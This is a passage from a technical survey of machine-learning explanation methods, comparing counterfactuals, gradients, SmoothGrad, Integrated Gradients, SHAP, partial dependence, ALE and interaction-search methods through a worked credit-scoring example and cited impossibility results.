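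An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding one is the same optimization problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, since both minimize d(x, x') over x' subject to f(x') differing from f(x). Wachter and colleagues accept this, and call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular algorithms for the two tasks are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the algorithms' solutions and check them on real datasets.

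Wachter and colleagues offer two reasons why the same calculation produces helpful advice about loans but baffling errors about photographs. Adversarial methods use unsuitable distances that spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world. They argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. "If your income had been higher" is intelligible because people know what income is and why a lender might consider it, while a pixel has almost no meaning by itself.

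The applicant's counterfactual passes these tests. It changes only account age, a feature everyone understands, and 0.509 is an ordinary value for it. It still resembles an adversarial example, because a tiny change reverses the decision and a slightly larger one restores the original decision. Meaningful features may even make a counterfactual more misleading, since readers generalize from them more readily than from a pixel.

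Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples do differ in two formal properties, their relation to the true label and how strictly they must stay close to the original input. The model must get an adversarial example wrong, but it can get a counterfactual right or wrong. By this standard, the approval at 0.509 is adversarial only if it is a mistake, for instance because the borrower would not repay. Two analysts could therefore agree about every output of the credit model and still disagree about whether the applicant's counterfactual is an adversarial example.

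### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues compare the models that fit the observed prediction with the smaller set that also fits the explanation. The 2025 version of their paper compared the two sets by *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random noise. To compute it, one draws n inputs at random and labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. One then finds the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and averages that agreement over many repetitions:

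R(F) = average of [max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)],

where σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ (and has nothing to do with LIME's width). For models with outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has complexity 1, and a set with only one model has complexity 0. An explanation was informative if it lowered this number. A revision of November 2026 replaced it with the comparison of prediction patterns described earlier. The results in the table hold on either definition. It includes two further kinds of explanation: SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over other inputs, and anchors, which are rules that give the same decision for most or all of the inputs they cover.

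| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes, or any polynomial | The slopes and their rate of change have known limits, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | Any continuous or differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or the score has a known maximum rate of change and the new score is given |
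| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | The model is any of the functions or trees in the row above |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The tree has any depth |

Gradients remain uninformative even when the model's steepness is limited, because the slope at a single point can still change without affecting the predictions on a finite sample. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because the small deviations from the line can have any slope.

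Limiting the curvature, or how fast the slope can change, prevents such alterations. Suppose a user measures a slope of 0.3 for income and knows that this slope changes by at most 1 per unit of income. The score must then keep rising as income increases by up to 0.3, and an income increase of 0.1 must raise the score by between 0.025 and 0.035. No such limit applies to the account-age spike because it has sharp corners. If the lender rounded off the peak so that the slope went from 10 to −10 over a distance of 0.001, the limit would have to be at least 20,000. A slope of 10 would then guarantee that the score keeps rising for only another 0.0005 units of account age.

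A known maximum rate of change (*Lipschitz continuity*) has a similar effect for counterfactuals. An account age of 0.510 would give the applicant a score of 0.45, which is 0.01 above the threshold. If the score can change by at most 10 per unit of account age, every value from 0.509 to 0.511 must also lead to approval. A shallow decision tree has limited capacity, since a tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points, each with one output. Fitting the original input and the counterfactual takes two of these, which leaves fewer to fit other inputs in arbitrary ways.

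A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative even without such limits, because it shows that the decision is the same at every closer input. In this example, the lender would also refuse every application that differs from the applicant's by a total of less than 0.004. That region contains about one in 23 million applicants, so a user can learn almost nothing about other people from an explanation that is informative in the formal sense. Practical algorithms also rarely guarantee the nearest counterfactual, because their searches can miss it.

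As another remedy, Günther and colleagues propose attaching a guarantee to the explanation. A *locally stable* gradient comes with a radius r and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. It is informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, whereas the gradient alone is not. Someone with enough access to the model has to establish the guarantee. Collecting more explanations doesn't replace it, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Without some limit on the model, gradients at a thousand applicants would not constrain its predictions for the others.

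### Smaller neighbourhoods for more complex models

These theorems allow for the worst model that fits the evidence, and trained models may be better behaved. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe how the size of usable neighbourhoods depends on the complexity of the model. They measure the quality of local explanations by taking an input x, generating an explanation at a random nearby point x', and checking how well it predicts the model's output at x:

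average of (g_x'(x) − f(x))².

They also define a factor ρ that measures how little the neighbourhoods of different training inputs overlap. With m training inputs, ρ is 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and can reach √m when none overlap.

An upper limit on the model's error on new data depends on both quantities and on its error on the training data. If the model is nearly linear, wide neighbourhoods give a good fit and overlap heavily, so both quantities are small. For a more complex model, either the neighbourhoods must shrink, which raises ρ, or the fit gets worse. When ρ reaches √m, the limit no longer constrains the error. If the credit model had 50 spikes side by side across the whole range of account age, a linear explanation would be exact only within each of a hundred separate stretches of width 0.01.

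Small neighbourhoods also cause problems for methods such as MAPLE, which fit explanations to a fixed dataset instead of generating new copies for each input. A sample of 100 applicants contains, on average, one person on the rising side of the spike, too few to estimate the slope there. Nagarajan and Li prove that explanations learned this way have a weaker guarantee on unseen data as neighbourhoods overlap less. In experiments with neural networks on several standard regression tasks, wider neighbourhoods narrowed the gap between the fit on training data and the fit on new data, but made the fit itself worse. At a moderate width the fit was still reasonable and ρ grew only as about m^0.2, so these networks were far from the worst case. The theoretical bounds become too loose to use when there are many features.

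### Whether accuracy at one point is enough

A defender of local methods can reply that none of this makes their results wrong. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is correct by definition, because the error of the linear prediction shrinks faster than the change itself. Some users only need to know the effect of such small changes. For example, a lender that rounds account ages to the nearest 0.002 can use the slope of 10 to calculate that rounding moves this applicant's score by up to 0.01.

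Günther and colleagues consider a related objection, that an explanation need only give the rationale for one decision. They answer that explanation algorithms also examine the model at other inputs, so their results necessarily depend on the model's behaviour there. This answer is stronger for LIME with a wide neighbourhood than for the gradient, which depends only on an arbitrarily small region around the input. Their case against the gradient is better put as a warning to anyone who wants to use it to predict the model's outputs for other inputs.

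Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that counterfactual methods rely on some view of which differences matter, because they select a few scenarios from a great many. This answers the defence that counterfactuals cannot be false because they come from the model itself. An explanation that simplifies can still be good. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, but it succeeds at low pressure and high temperature, where those interactions hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution simplified badly by assuming that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while deposits from farms travelled much further, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

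One test Sullivan considers is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. The nearest counterfactual explains the applicant's refusal by mentioning only account age. If features are removed by replacing their values with random ones, removing income and loan length turns the refusal into an approval 40% of the time. Removing only account age leaves the refusal in place 99.8% of the time.

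## Attribution scores that average over other inputs

A slope or a narrow linear fit depends only on how the model behaves close to one input. Three widely used methods also average over other inputs. SmoothGrad averages slopes at randomly altered copies of the input, Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a line from a reference input to the input being explained, and SHAP averages changes in the output over many reference inputs. Such an average doesn't show how much the individual effects vary, so a constant effect and a mixture of opposite effects can produce the same number. Readers may still take the average as evidence of a stable effect because it draws on more of the model than a single slope does.

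### SmoothGrad

When researchers colour each pixel of a photograph by its slope, the resulting map often looks like scattered noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes fluctuate at scales too small to matter. They moved a photograph gradually towards a second one that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

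SmoothGrad score for feature j = (1/n)·Σ (slope of f in feature j at x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

As with LIME, the score for account age depends on the width, σ. With the loan type kept at secured, the refused applicant's score is 10 when σ is 0.001, 1.4 when σ is 0.01 and 0.002 when σ is 0.1. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range, which would reduce the score to almost zero. That suits a reader who regards the spike as a quirk, but the score is low because slopes of 10 and −10 cancel, and the applicant is still only 0.004 away from approval.

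Smilkov and colleagues chose the recommended range by eye because they had no accepted way to measure the quality of a map, and they found that the best level varied from image to image. They also allowed that the raw maps might be accurate and that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove part of the explanation.

Ignoring the sign of each slope gave clearer maps for everyday photographs. A ball can be darker than its background in one picture and lighter in another, so brightening its pixels can raise or lower the score. Dropping the sign is harmless if the aim is to show where the ball is, but someone looking for a stable effect needs it. Without the sign, loan length in the credit model would score 0.4 for both secured and unsecured loans.

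### Integrated Gradients

A slope can be zero even though the feature has done a great deal to bring the output to its present level. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, but the output is 1 higher than at an input of 0. Their method compares the input x with a baseline x', such as a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line between the two:

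Integrated Gradients score for feature j = (xⱼ − x'ⱼ) · (average slope of f in feature j between x' and x).

With a baseline of 0, the score in their example is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For suitably smooth models, the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x').

In the credit model, the account-age score is s at the applicant minus s at the baseline. A baseline of 0 gives 0.05, and a baseline of 0.51 gives −0.05. A baseline of 0.515 gives zero, because the line from there to the applicant's 0.505 passes over the peak and the rise cancels the fall. The slope at the applicant is 10 in all three cases.

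The score for loan length depends on the baseline's loan type. If the baseline is an unsecured loan of length 0, the line passes through fractional loan types that no real applicant could have. The slope for loan length changes from −0.4 to +0.4 along it and averages zero, so loan type receives the loan's whole contribution of 0.20. If the baseline is a secured loan of length 0, the slope is 0.4 throughout, so loan length receives the 0.20.

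### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. An analyst draws a reference applicant at random, then switches the features one at a time, in random order, to the values of the applicant under study. A feature's score is the average change in the output when its turn comes. As a formula,

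SHAP score for feature j = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S with j added) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The term v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from reference applicants. Because the features in the credit model are independent, the analyst can draw the remaining values without regard to those in S.

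Income and account age each add to the score separately, so the SHAP score for each is its contribution for this applicant minus its average contribution. Income gets 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and account age gets 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049. Loan length and loan type interact, so their SHAP scores average over both orders of switching them to the applicant's values. Switching the length first changes nothing on average, since half the reference applicants have secured loans and half have unsecured ones. Switching the type first raises the average by 0.20, and then setting the length to 0.5 makes no difference because 0.5 is the average length. Loan type therefore gets 0.2 and loan length gets zero. The four scores add up to 0.249, which is the applicant's score of 0.40 minus the population mean of 0.151.

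| Method and reference | Income | Loan length | Loan type | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 10 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsecured baseline with every other value 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients, secured baseline with income 0.5, length 0 and account age 0.515 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, whole population | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.049 |

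Income has the same effect on every applicant's score, yet its SHAP score is zero here because this applicant's income is average. The SHAP score would be 0.03 at an income of 0.6 and −0.03 at 0.4, although the slope is 0.3 in both cases. The sign of the SHAP score depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below average. Account age has the same SHAP score, 0.049, at 0.505 and 0.515, even though the slope is 10 at the first value and −10 at the second.

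These choices also produce large disagreements in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that researchers who report attributions should always state the reference they used.

One response is to choose reference inputs that resemble the input under study. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues) proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives nearby reference inputs more weight. The scores match those of ordinary SHAP when the neighbourhood is very wide and shrink to zero as it narrows. Trying many widths requires no further model runs, because only the weights change.

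In one of their tests, a model predicted bicycle rentals for a hot day, with a normalized temperature of 0.82 compared with a median of 0.50. Temperature had a positive score under ordinary SHAP and a negative one in a narrow neighbourhood. Similarly, the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 across all the data, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of that temperature. The local correlation is weak, but the change of sign suggests that temperature may have a different effect on hot days.

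Neighbourhood SHAP still measures a difference from an average rather than a slope. If the neighbourhood is narrow enough to stay on the rising side of the spike, account age contributes 0.05 on average, the same as it does for the applicant. Its score is therefore zero, even though the slope is 10.

### Why the scores cannot settle how a model behaves nearby

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably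 smooth models.

They treat the reader of an explanation as someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose the reader wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers the output within a distance δ of its present value. The reader sees only the attribution score and decides, perhaps with some randomness, whether to reject the hypothesis that the output rises. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

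specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A reader who ignores the score and tosses a coin achieves equality, so no use of the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, some reference inputs must have values of the feature outside the window of width 2δ. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine either behaviour inside the window with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

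To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that behave differently but receive the same score. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, completeness and linearity fix a feature's score as its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the reference inputs. One can keep the function unchanged inside the window and add a sloping line outside it. This shifts the average without changing the value at the input, so a suitable slope can produce any score. Two models with opposite behaviour inside the window can therefore receive the same score. A reader who rejects the hypothesis with probability p after seeing that score will do so with the same probability for both models, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p.

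In the credit model, each version of the account-age function s in the table gives the refused applicant the same score of 0.40 and leaves the SHAP scores of the other features unchanged.

| Account-age function | SHAP score for account age | Applicant's score if account age rises to 0.509 |
|---|---|---|
| Original spike, with its peak at 0.51 | 0.049 | 0.44 |
| The same spike moved so that its peak is at 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.36 |
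| A plateau at 0.05 from 0.50 to 0.51, falling to 0 at 0.49 and 0.52 | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| Original spike, plus a line rising from 0.52 at a rate of 0.425 | 0 | 0.44 |

The four SHAP scores alone don't show whether a slightly older account would help, hurt or make no difference. In the last row, which shows the reverse problem, the model behaves exactly as before near the applicant, but the SHAP score for account age falls to zero because other people's accounts now raise their predictions more.

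Even with a smaller window, complete and linear scores are not guaranteed to distinguish a nearly flat response from a clearly sloping one any better than guessing. The plain gradient can do so without error if the window is small enough.

People do use the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Someone who applied the same reasoning to the credit model would conclude that income has no effect.

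### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used three image datasets and five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for twenty test examples.

The experimenters used the networks' attribution scores for two prediction tasks. In the *recourse* task, they used a feature's score to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. In the *spurious feature* task, they used the size of the score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network. They got similar results with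 limits from 1% to 50%.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but not in many other cases. On the image datasets, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for a local slope to hold over the whole window. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at its average, but Bilodeau and colleagues saw no way to know this in advance.

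These 2024 results are strong evidence against reading a SHAP score as the direction of an effect in small networks of this kind. They don't show that the scores are useless for other purposes. Both tasks concern changes to one feature near one input, which favours methods that examine the model there. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, and the experimenters approximated SHAP by masking groups of pixels. Chance performance on single pixels is weak evidence about whether a heat map can show which object in a photograph the network responded to.

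### Scores as shares of a difference

A defender of these methods can say that the scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between one output and a reference output among the features, and that they do this correctly. The applicant's income contributes nothing to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.

To use the scores in this way, a reader has to choose a reference that suits the question. The lender refused the applicant, yet none of the applicant's SHAP scores is negative, because the model's score of 0.40 is well above the population mean and the calculation doesn't use the approval threshold. If the analyst draws reference applicants only from those the lender approved, the SHAP scores are about −0.06 for income, −0.11 for loan length, 0 for loan type and 0.05 for account age. These scores show where the applicant falls short of a typical successful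 one, which is a sensible basis for a list of reasons. They don't show what would happen if the applicant's income rose by 0.1.

No single method is obviously right, even for dividing a gap. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. When the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the output. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs are raised. They call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

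Another defence, which is correct, is that the theorem covers only the worst models in a rich class. The result no longer holds when the analyst knows enough about the model. If the model is linear, for example, dividing a SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact slope, except when that distance is zero, as it is for this applicant's income. Knowing only that the model's slopes are bounded is not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' construction also works with such functions.

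They also give an example in which the scores are still unreliable on average over models. The models have the form a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. The analyst explains each model at x = 1, using reference inputs with a mean of 0 for which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. A complete and linear score then has the opposite sign from the slope at that point in more than a quarter of the models.

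Günther and colleagues extend their negative result for SHAP on decision trees of any depth to models that add up one such tree per feature. SHAP should work best on these models, because it recovers each tree's value exactly, apart from a constant. But the scores for one applicant give each tree's value, relative to its average, only at that applicant's feature values, and a deep enough tree can take almost any values elsewhere. For the account-age function s, a score of 0.049 at 0.505 means that s is 0.049 above its mean there, but we can't infer the value of s at 0.509 from that score.

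### Robust explanations and stable effects

Researchers often want explanations to be *robust*, meaning that a small change in the input should change the scores only slightly. Robustness is a property of the explanation method and is easy to confuse with the stability of an effect, but either can hold without the other.

Two people match the refused applicant except that their account ages are 0.283 and 0.285. Each has a score of 0.35 and needs another 0.09. The nearest counterfactual, measured by total change, lengthens the first person's loan by 0.225 but raises the second person's account age by 0.224. The recommended feature changes even though a longer loan has exactly the same effect on both scores. Conversely, SmoothGrad with σ at 0.1 gives account age an attribution score between −0.024 and 0.024 for every applicant, and this score varies smoothly from one applicant to the next,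 even though the model's actual slope jumps between 0, 10 and −10.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that robustness can conflict with usefulness. They call an attribution method *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a change to the input within some distance δ would bring the user a sufficient improvement, its scores point in the direction of such a change. They treat a method as robust if its scores change continuously with the input. They show that, for a very broad range of user goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

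The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a user can move by at most 1 and wants to increase the output by at least 0.5. Anyone below −0.25 can succeed only by moving left, and anyone above 0.25 only by moving right. Between those points, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25, so a continuous score must equal zero somewhere between them. At that input, the score gives the user no direction, even though the user could succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad gives a score of 2x for this function at any noise level, so it is continuous and fails at x = 0.

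Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a program that checks the contrast between a person and the background in a profile picture. Darkening the background would have been enough to get one rejected picture accepted, but the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, and neither SHAP nor LIME pointed to a change that would help.

The conflict doesn't arise when the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The nearest counterfactual is then both robust and recourse sensitive. Linear models meet this condition, but many others don't. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving users several options at once, so that the explanation need not jump from one to another. When a method can give only one, they would put useful advice ahead of robustness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)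 proves a related result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear.

Smoothing can make scores robust whatever the model is like, so robust scores are not evidence of a stable effect. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a second proposal, Smoothed SHAP, which averages the SHAP scores of nearby inputs and can misreport the model's behaviour at the input itself. They find it more useful for comparison with the ordinary SHAP scores. For a 42-year-old in an income dataset, age had a positive SHAP score and education a negative one, but both signs reversed after averaging over similar people. An analyst who saw only the smoothed scores would have missed this reversal.

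## Measuring how an effect varies across inputs

An average of local effects can hide that a feature raises the prediction for some inputs and lowers it for others, whichever inputs are averaged. An analyst who can query the model freely can instead change the feature in the same way for many applicants and record how each prediction changes. The distribution of these changes shows how widely an effect seen for one applicant holds for others. Summarizing it with one or two numbers can again hide differences between applicants, because very different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation.

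### Average curves and individual curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the *partial dependence* plot in 2001, and it remains one of the most common ways to show a feature's effect on a whole model. The analyst sets feature j to a value a for every applicant in a dataset, leaves the other features alone and averages the outputs. Repeating this for many values of a gives a curve:

PD(a) = (1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to a).

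An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve is the same calculation for a single applicant, so it involves no averaging:

ICEᵢ(a) = f(xᵢ with feature j set to a).

At every value of a, the partial dependence is the mean of the ICE curves. For loan length in the credit model, that mean is flat at 0.151, but the ICE curves are straight lines that rise by 0.4 over the full range for secured loans and fall by 0.4 for unsecured ones. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that loan length has no influence.

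The ICE curves for income are parallel lines with slope 0.3, so their average, the partial dependence, has the same slope. The curves for account age are also parallel and all have the same spike, so their average shows the spike at full height. But a grid of 20 equally spaced values from 0 to 1 has no values between 0.474 and 0.526, where the spike lies, so the plot would show a flat line.

When features are correlated, partial dependence can require outputs for combinations of values that never occur. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) reduce this problem by making only small changes to inputs whose value of the feature is already close by:

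ALE(a) = ∫ (average slope in feature j among inputs with xⱼ = z) dz, where z runs from the feature's lowest value up to a.

To estimate an ALE curve, the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For each applicant in an interval, the analyst subtracts the model's output at the interval's lower edge from its output at the upper edge. The analyst then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. The ALE curve for loan length is also flat, because each interval contains equal numbers of secured and unsecured loans. With 20 equal intervals, the curve for account age is flat too, because the spike begins and ends inside the interval from 0.50 to 0.55.

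A reader interested in one applicant can narrow the average to similar people. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) redraws a feature's curve using only real cases that resemble the chosen case on selected features. It uses the most similar 5% of the data, with a minimum of 50 cases. If a user selects loan type for the refused applicant, the curve for loan length comes from secured loans and rises at a rate of 0.4. The tool compares different people instead of changing one person's data, so its curve matches the feature's effect only if the remaining features do not vary with that feature. Kleinau and colleagues also cite work showing that people can manipulate single-feature partial dependence plots to hide discrimination.

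### Measures of spread

With dozens of features, nobody can inspect every ICE curve, so analysts also summarize local effects in numbers. Max Morris proposed an inexpensive way to do this in 1991, for screening the inputs of computer simulations. Starting from a random point, the analyst changes one input at a time by a fixed step Δ and calculates an *elementary effect* for each:

elementary effect of feature j at x = [f(x with Δ added to feature j) − f(x)] / Δ.

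Repeating this from several starting points gives a sample of effects for each feature. Morris summarized the sample by its mean and standard deviation. Later users added the mean of the absolute values, because positive and negative effects cancel in the ordinary mean. A standard deviation of zero means the feature had the same effect at every point sampled. A large standard deviation means the effect depends on the other features, the feature's own value, or both.

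Variance-based measures, which go back to the mathematician Ilya Sobol, start from the output instead. They ask how much of the variance of the output across the population is due to each feature. For independent features, the two usual indices are

first-order share = Var(average output given xⱼ) / Var(f),

total share = average of Var(f given all features except xⱼ) / Var(f).

The first-order share measures how much the partial dependence curve varies. The total share measures how much the output still varies when every other feature is fixed, so it also includes interactions. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that a good pair of importance measures should be equal exactly when a feature's contribution adds to the rest without interacting, so a gap between them reveals an interaction. The first-order and total shares have this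 property when the features are independent. For correlated features, they propose following individual slopes along paths through the data and taking the variance of the resulting curves.

The table gives both kinds of measure for the credit model, with Morris's step shrunk until the elementary effects become slopes.

| Feature | Mean slope | Mean absolute slope | Standard deviation of slope | First-order share | Total share |
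|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Loan length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 21.9% |
| Account age | 0 | 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loan type | – | – | – | 65.7% | 87.6% |

The total shares add up to more than 100% because the interaction between loan length and loan type counts towards both.

Account age has by far the most variable slope but contributes almost none of the variance. The slope is the change in score divided by the size of the step, so a rise of 0.1 over a distance of 0.01 gives a slope of 10, or 100 when squared. Only 2% of inputs have a slope this steep, but they bring the mean squared slope to 2, compared with 0.09 for income. The variance depends on the size of the change, which is never more than 0.1 and is zero for most people. If the spike in the lender's model were the same height but half as wide, the standard deviation of the slope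 would rise to 2 and the share of variance would fall to about 0.05%.

For an independent feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the variance it accounts for in total to at most its mean squared slope divided by π². This limit is 0.0091 for income, close to the true value of 0.0075. For account age it is 0.2, about 3,000 times the true value. A feature with a small mean squared slope must therefore account for little of the variance, but a feature with a large one may also account for little.

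The disagreement shrinks if the analyst takes larger steps. With steps of 0.1 from random starting points, the standard deviation of the elementary effects for account age falls from 1.41 to 0.12. Morris's method commonly uses four values for each input (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and steps of 2/3, and with those settings every elementary effect for account age is zero. Zhu and Apley consider derivative-based indices, including Morris's, problematic for models fitted to data. The spike supports that view if the analyst wants to know which features matter over realistic changes. But an analyst looking for odd local behaviour would do better with small steps, because variance shares make the spike look negligible.

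Loan length and account age have something else in common that the table can't separate. Both have a mean slope of zero and a large standard deviation relative to it, but the variation has different causes. One can split the variance of the slope into a part due to the feature's own value and a part due to the background:

Var(slope) = Var(average slope at each value of xⱼ) + average of Var(slope among inputs with the same xⱼ).

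These parts are 0 and 0.16 for loan length, and 2 and 0 for account age. Loan length therefore affects people differently, while account age has the same effect on everyone who starts from the same value.

Another way to measure heterogeneity is to compare regions of the data. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) proposes an index that does this. The analyst divides the data into regions and calculates each input's normalized sensitivity in each one. The index is half the absolute difference in an input's sensitivity between two regions, averaged over all pairs of regions and summed over all inputs. In the credit model, the index is zero when applicants are divided by loan type and sensitivity is measured as share of variance. For both secured and unsecured loans, income accounts for 35.9% of the variance, loan length for 63.8% and account age for 0.3%. The effect of loan length is completely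 reversed between the two groups, but the index doesn't reflect this because variance doesn't depend on the sign of an effect.

### Searching for regions of uniform effect

If an effect differs between people, the next step is to find out which people. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, search for groups whose ICE curves have the same shape. They first subtract each curve's own mean, so that two people with different scores but the same response have identical curves. The algorithm then tries every possible split, such as "income at most 0.5" against "income above 0.5", on each of the other features. It scores a group by adding up the squared distances between its curves and their average,

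loss = Σ over grid values a, Σ over people i in the group, (centred curveᵢ(a) − group average(a))²,

and chooses the split with the lowest total loss for the two groups. It repeats the procedure within each group. Because the mean-centred curves contain only the feature's own effect and its interactions, the loss depends on the interactions alone. When the features are independent, the average squared distance over the whole population equals the gap between Sobol's total and first-order indices, before dividing by the output variance.

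Splitting the population by income leaves both rising and falling curves for loan length in each group and hardly changes the loss. Splitting by loan type reduces the loss to zero, and the standard deviation of the slope falls from 0.4 to 0 in each half. The effect of loan length therefore depends on loan type, and any claim about it has to include that condition.

Without a stopping rule, the search could continue until each group held one person. REPID limits the number of successive splits and sets a minimum group size. It also stops when a new split reduces the loss by less than a chosen fraction of the previous reduction. In a simulation with 500 cases, Herbinger and colleagues made the effect of one feature depend strongly on a second and weakly on a third. The first split used the second feature and removed 83.5% of the loss, and later splits on the third removed another 14%.

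They also examined a model of survival on the Titanic. The average curve for age fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. They then split the curves by sex, class and fare. The predicted chance of survival fell sharply with age among men from the middle and lower classes, but stayed high at every age for women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class. These splits, along with one by port of embarkation that contributed little, removed 64% of the variation between the curves, leaving 36% within the groups.

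REPID finds separate regions for each feature. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) extend it into GADGET, which adds up the loss over several features and finds one set of regions for all of them. GADGET can also use the slopes behind ALE, or SHAP scores, in place of ICE curves. They prove that the loss eventually reaches zero if GADGET may split on every feature involved in an interaction. SHAP divides an interaction between the features involved, so a plot of SHAP scores against loan length would have slopes of +0.2 and −0.2 until the analyst recalculated the scores within each loan type. In a simulation with complicated interactions, the search usually stopped too early without this recalculation.

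One application used a model fitted to the risk categories that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, had assigned to defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. Predicted risk fell quickly with age among defendants with few prior crimes and slowly among those with more than four. On average, the model's predictions differed only slightly by ethnicity and sex, but the differences were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few. An audit using only the average curves would have understated the differences for both groups.

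### How much of the data a region holds

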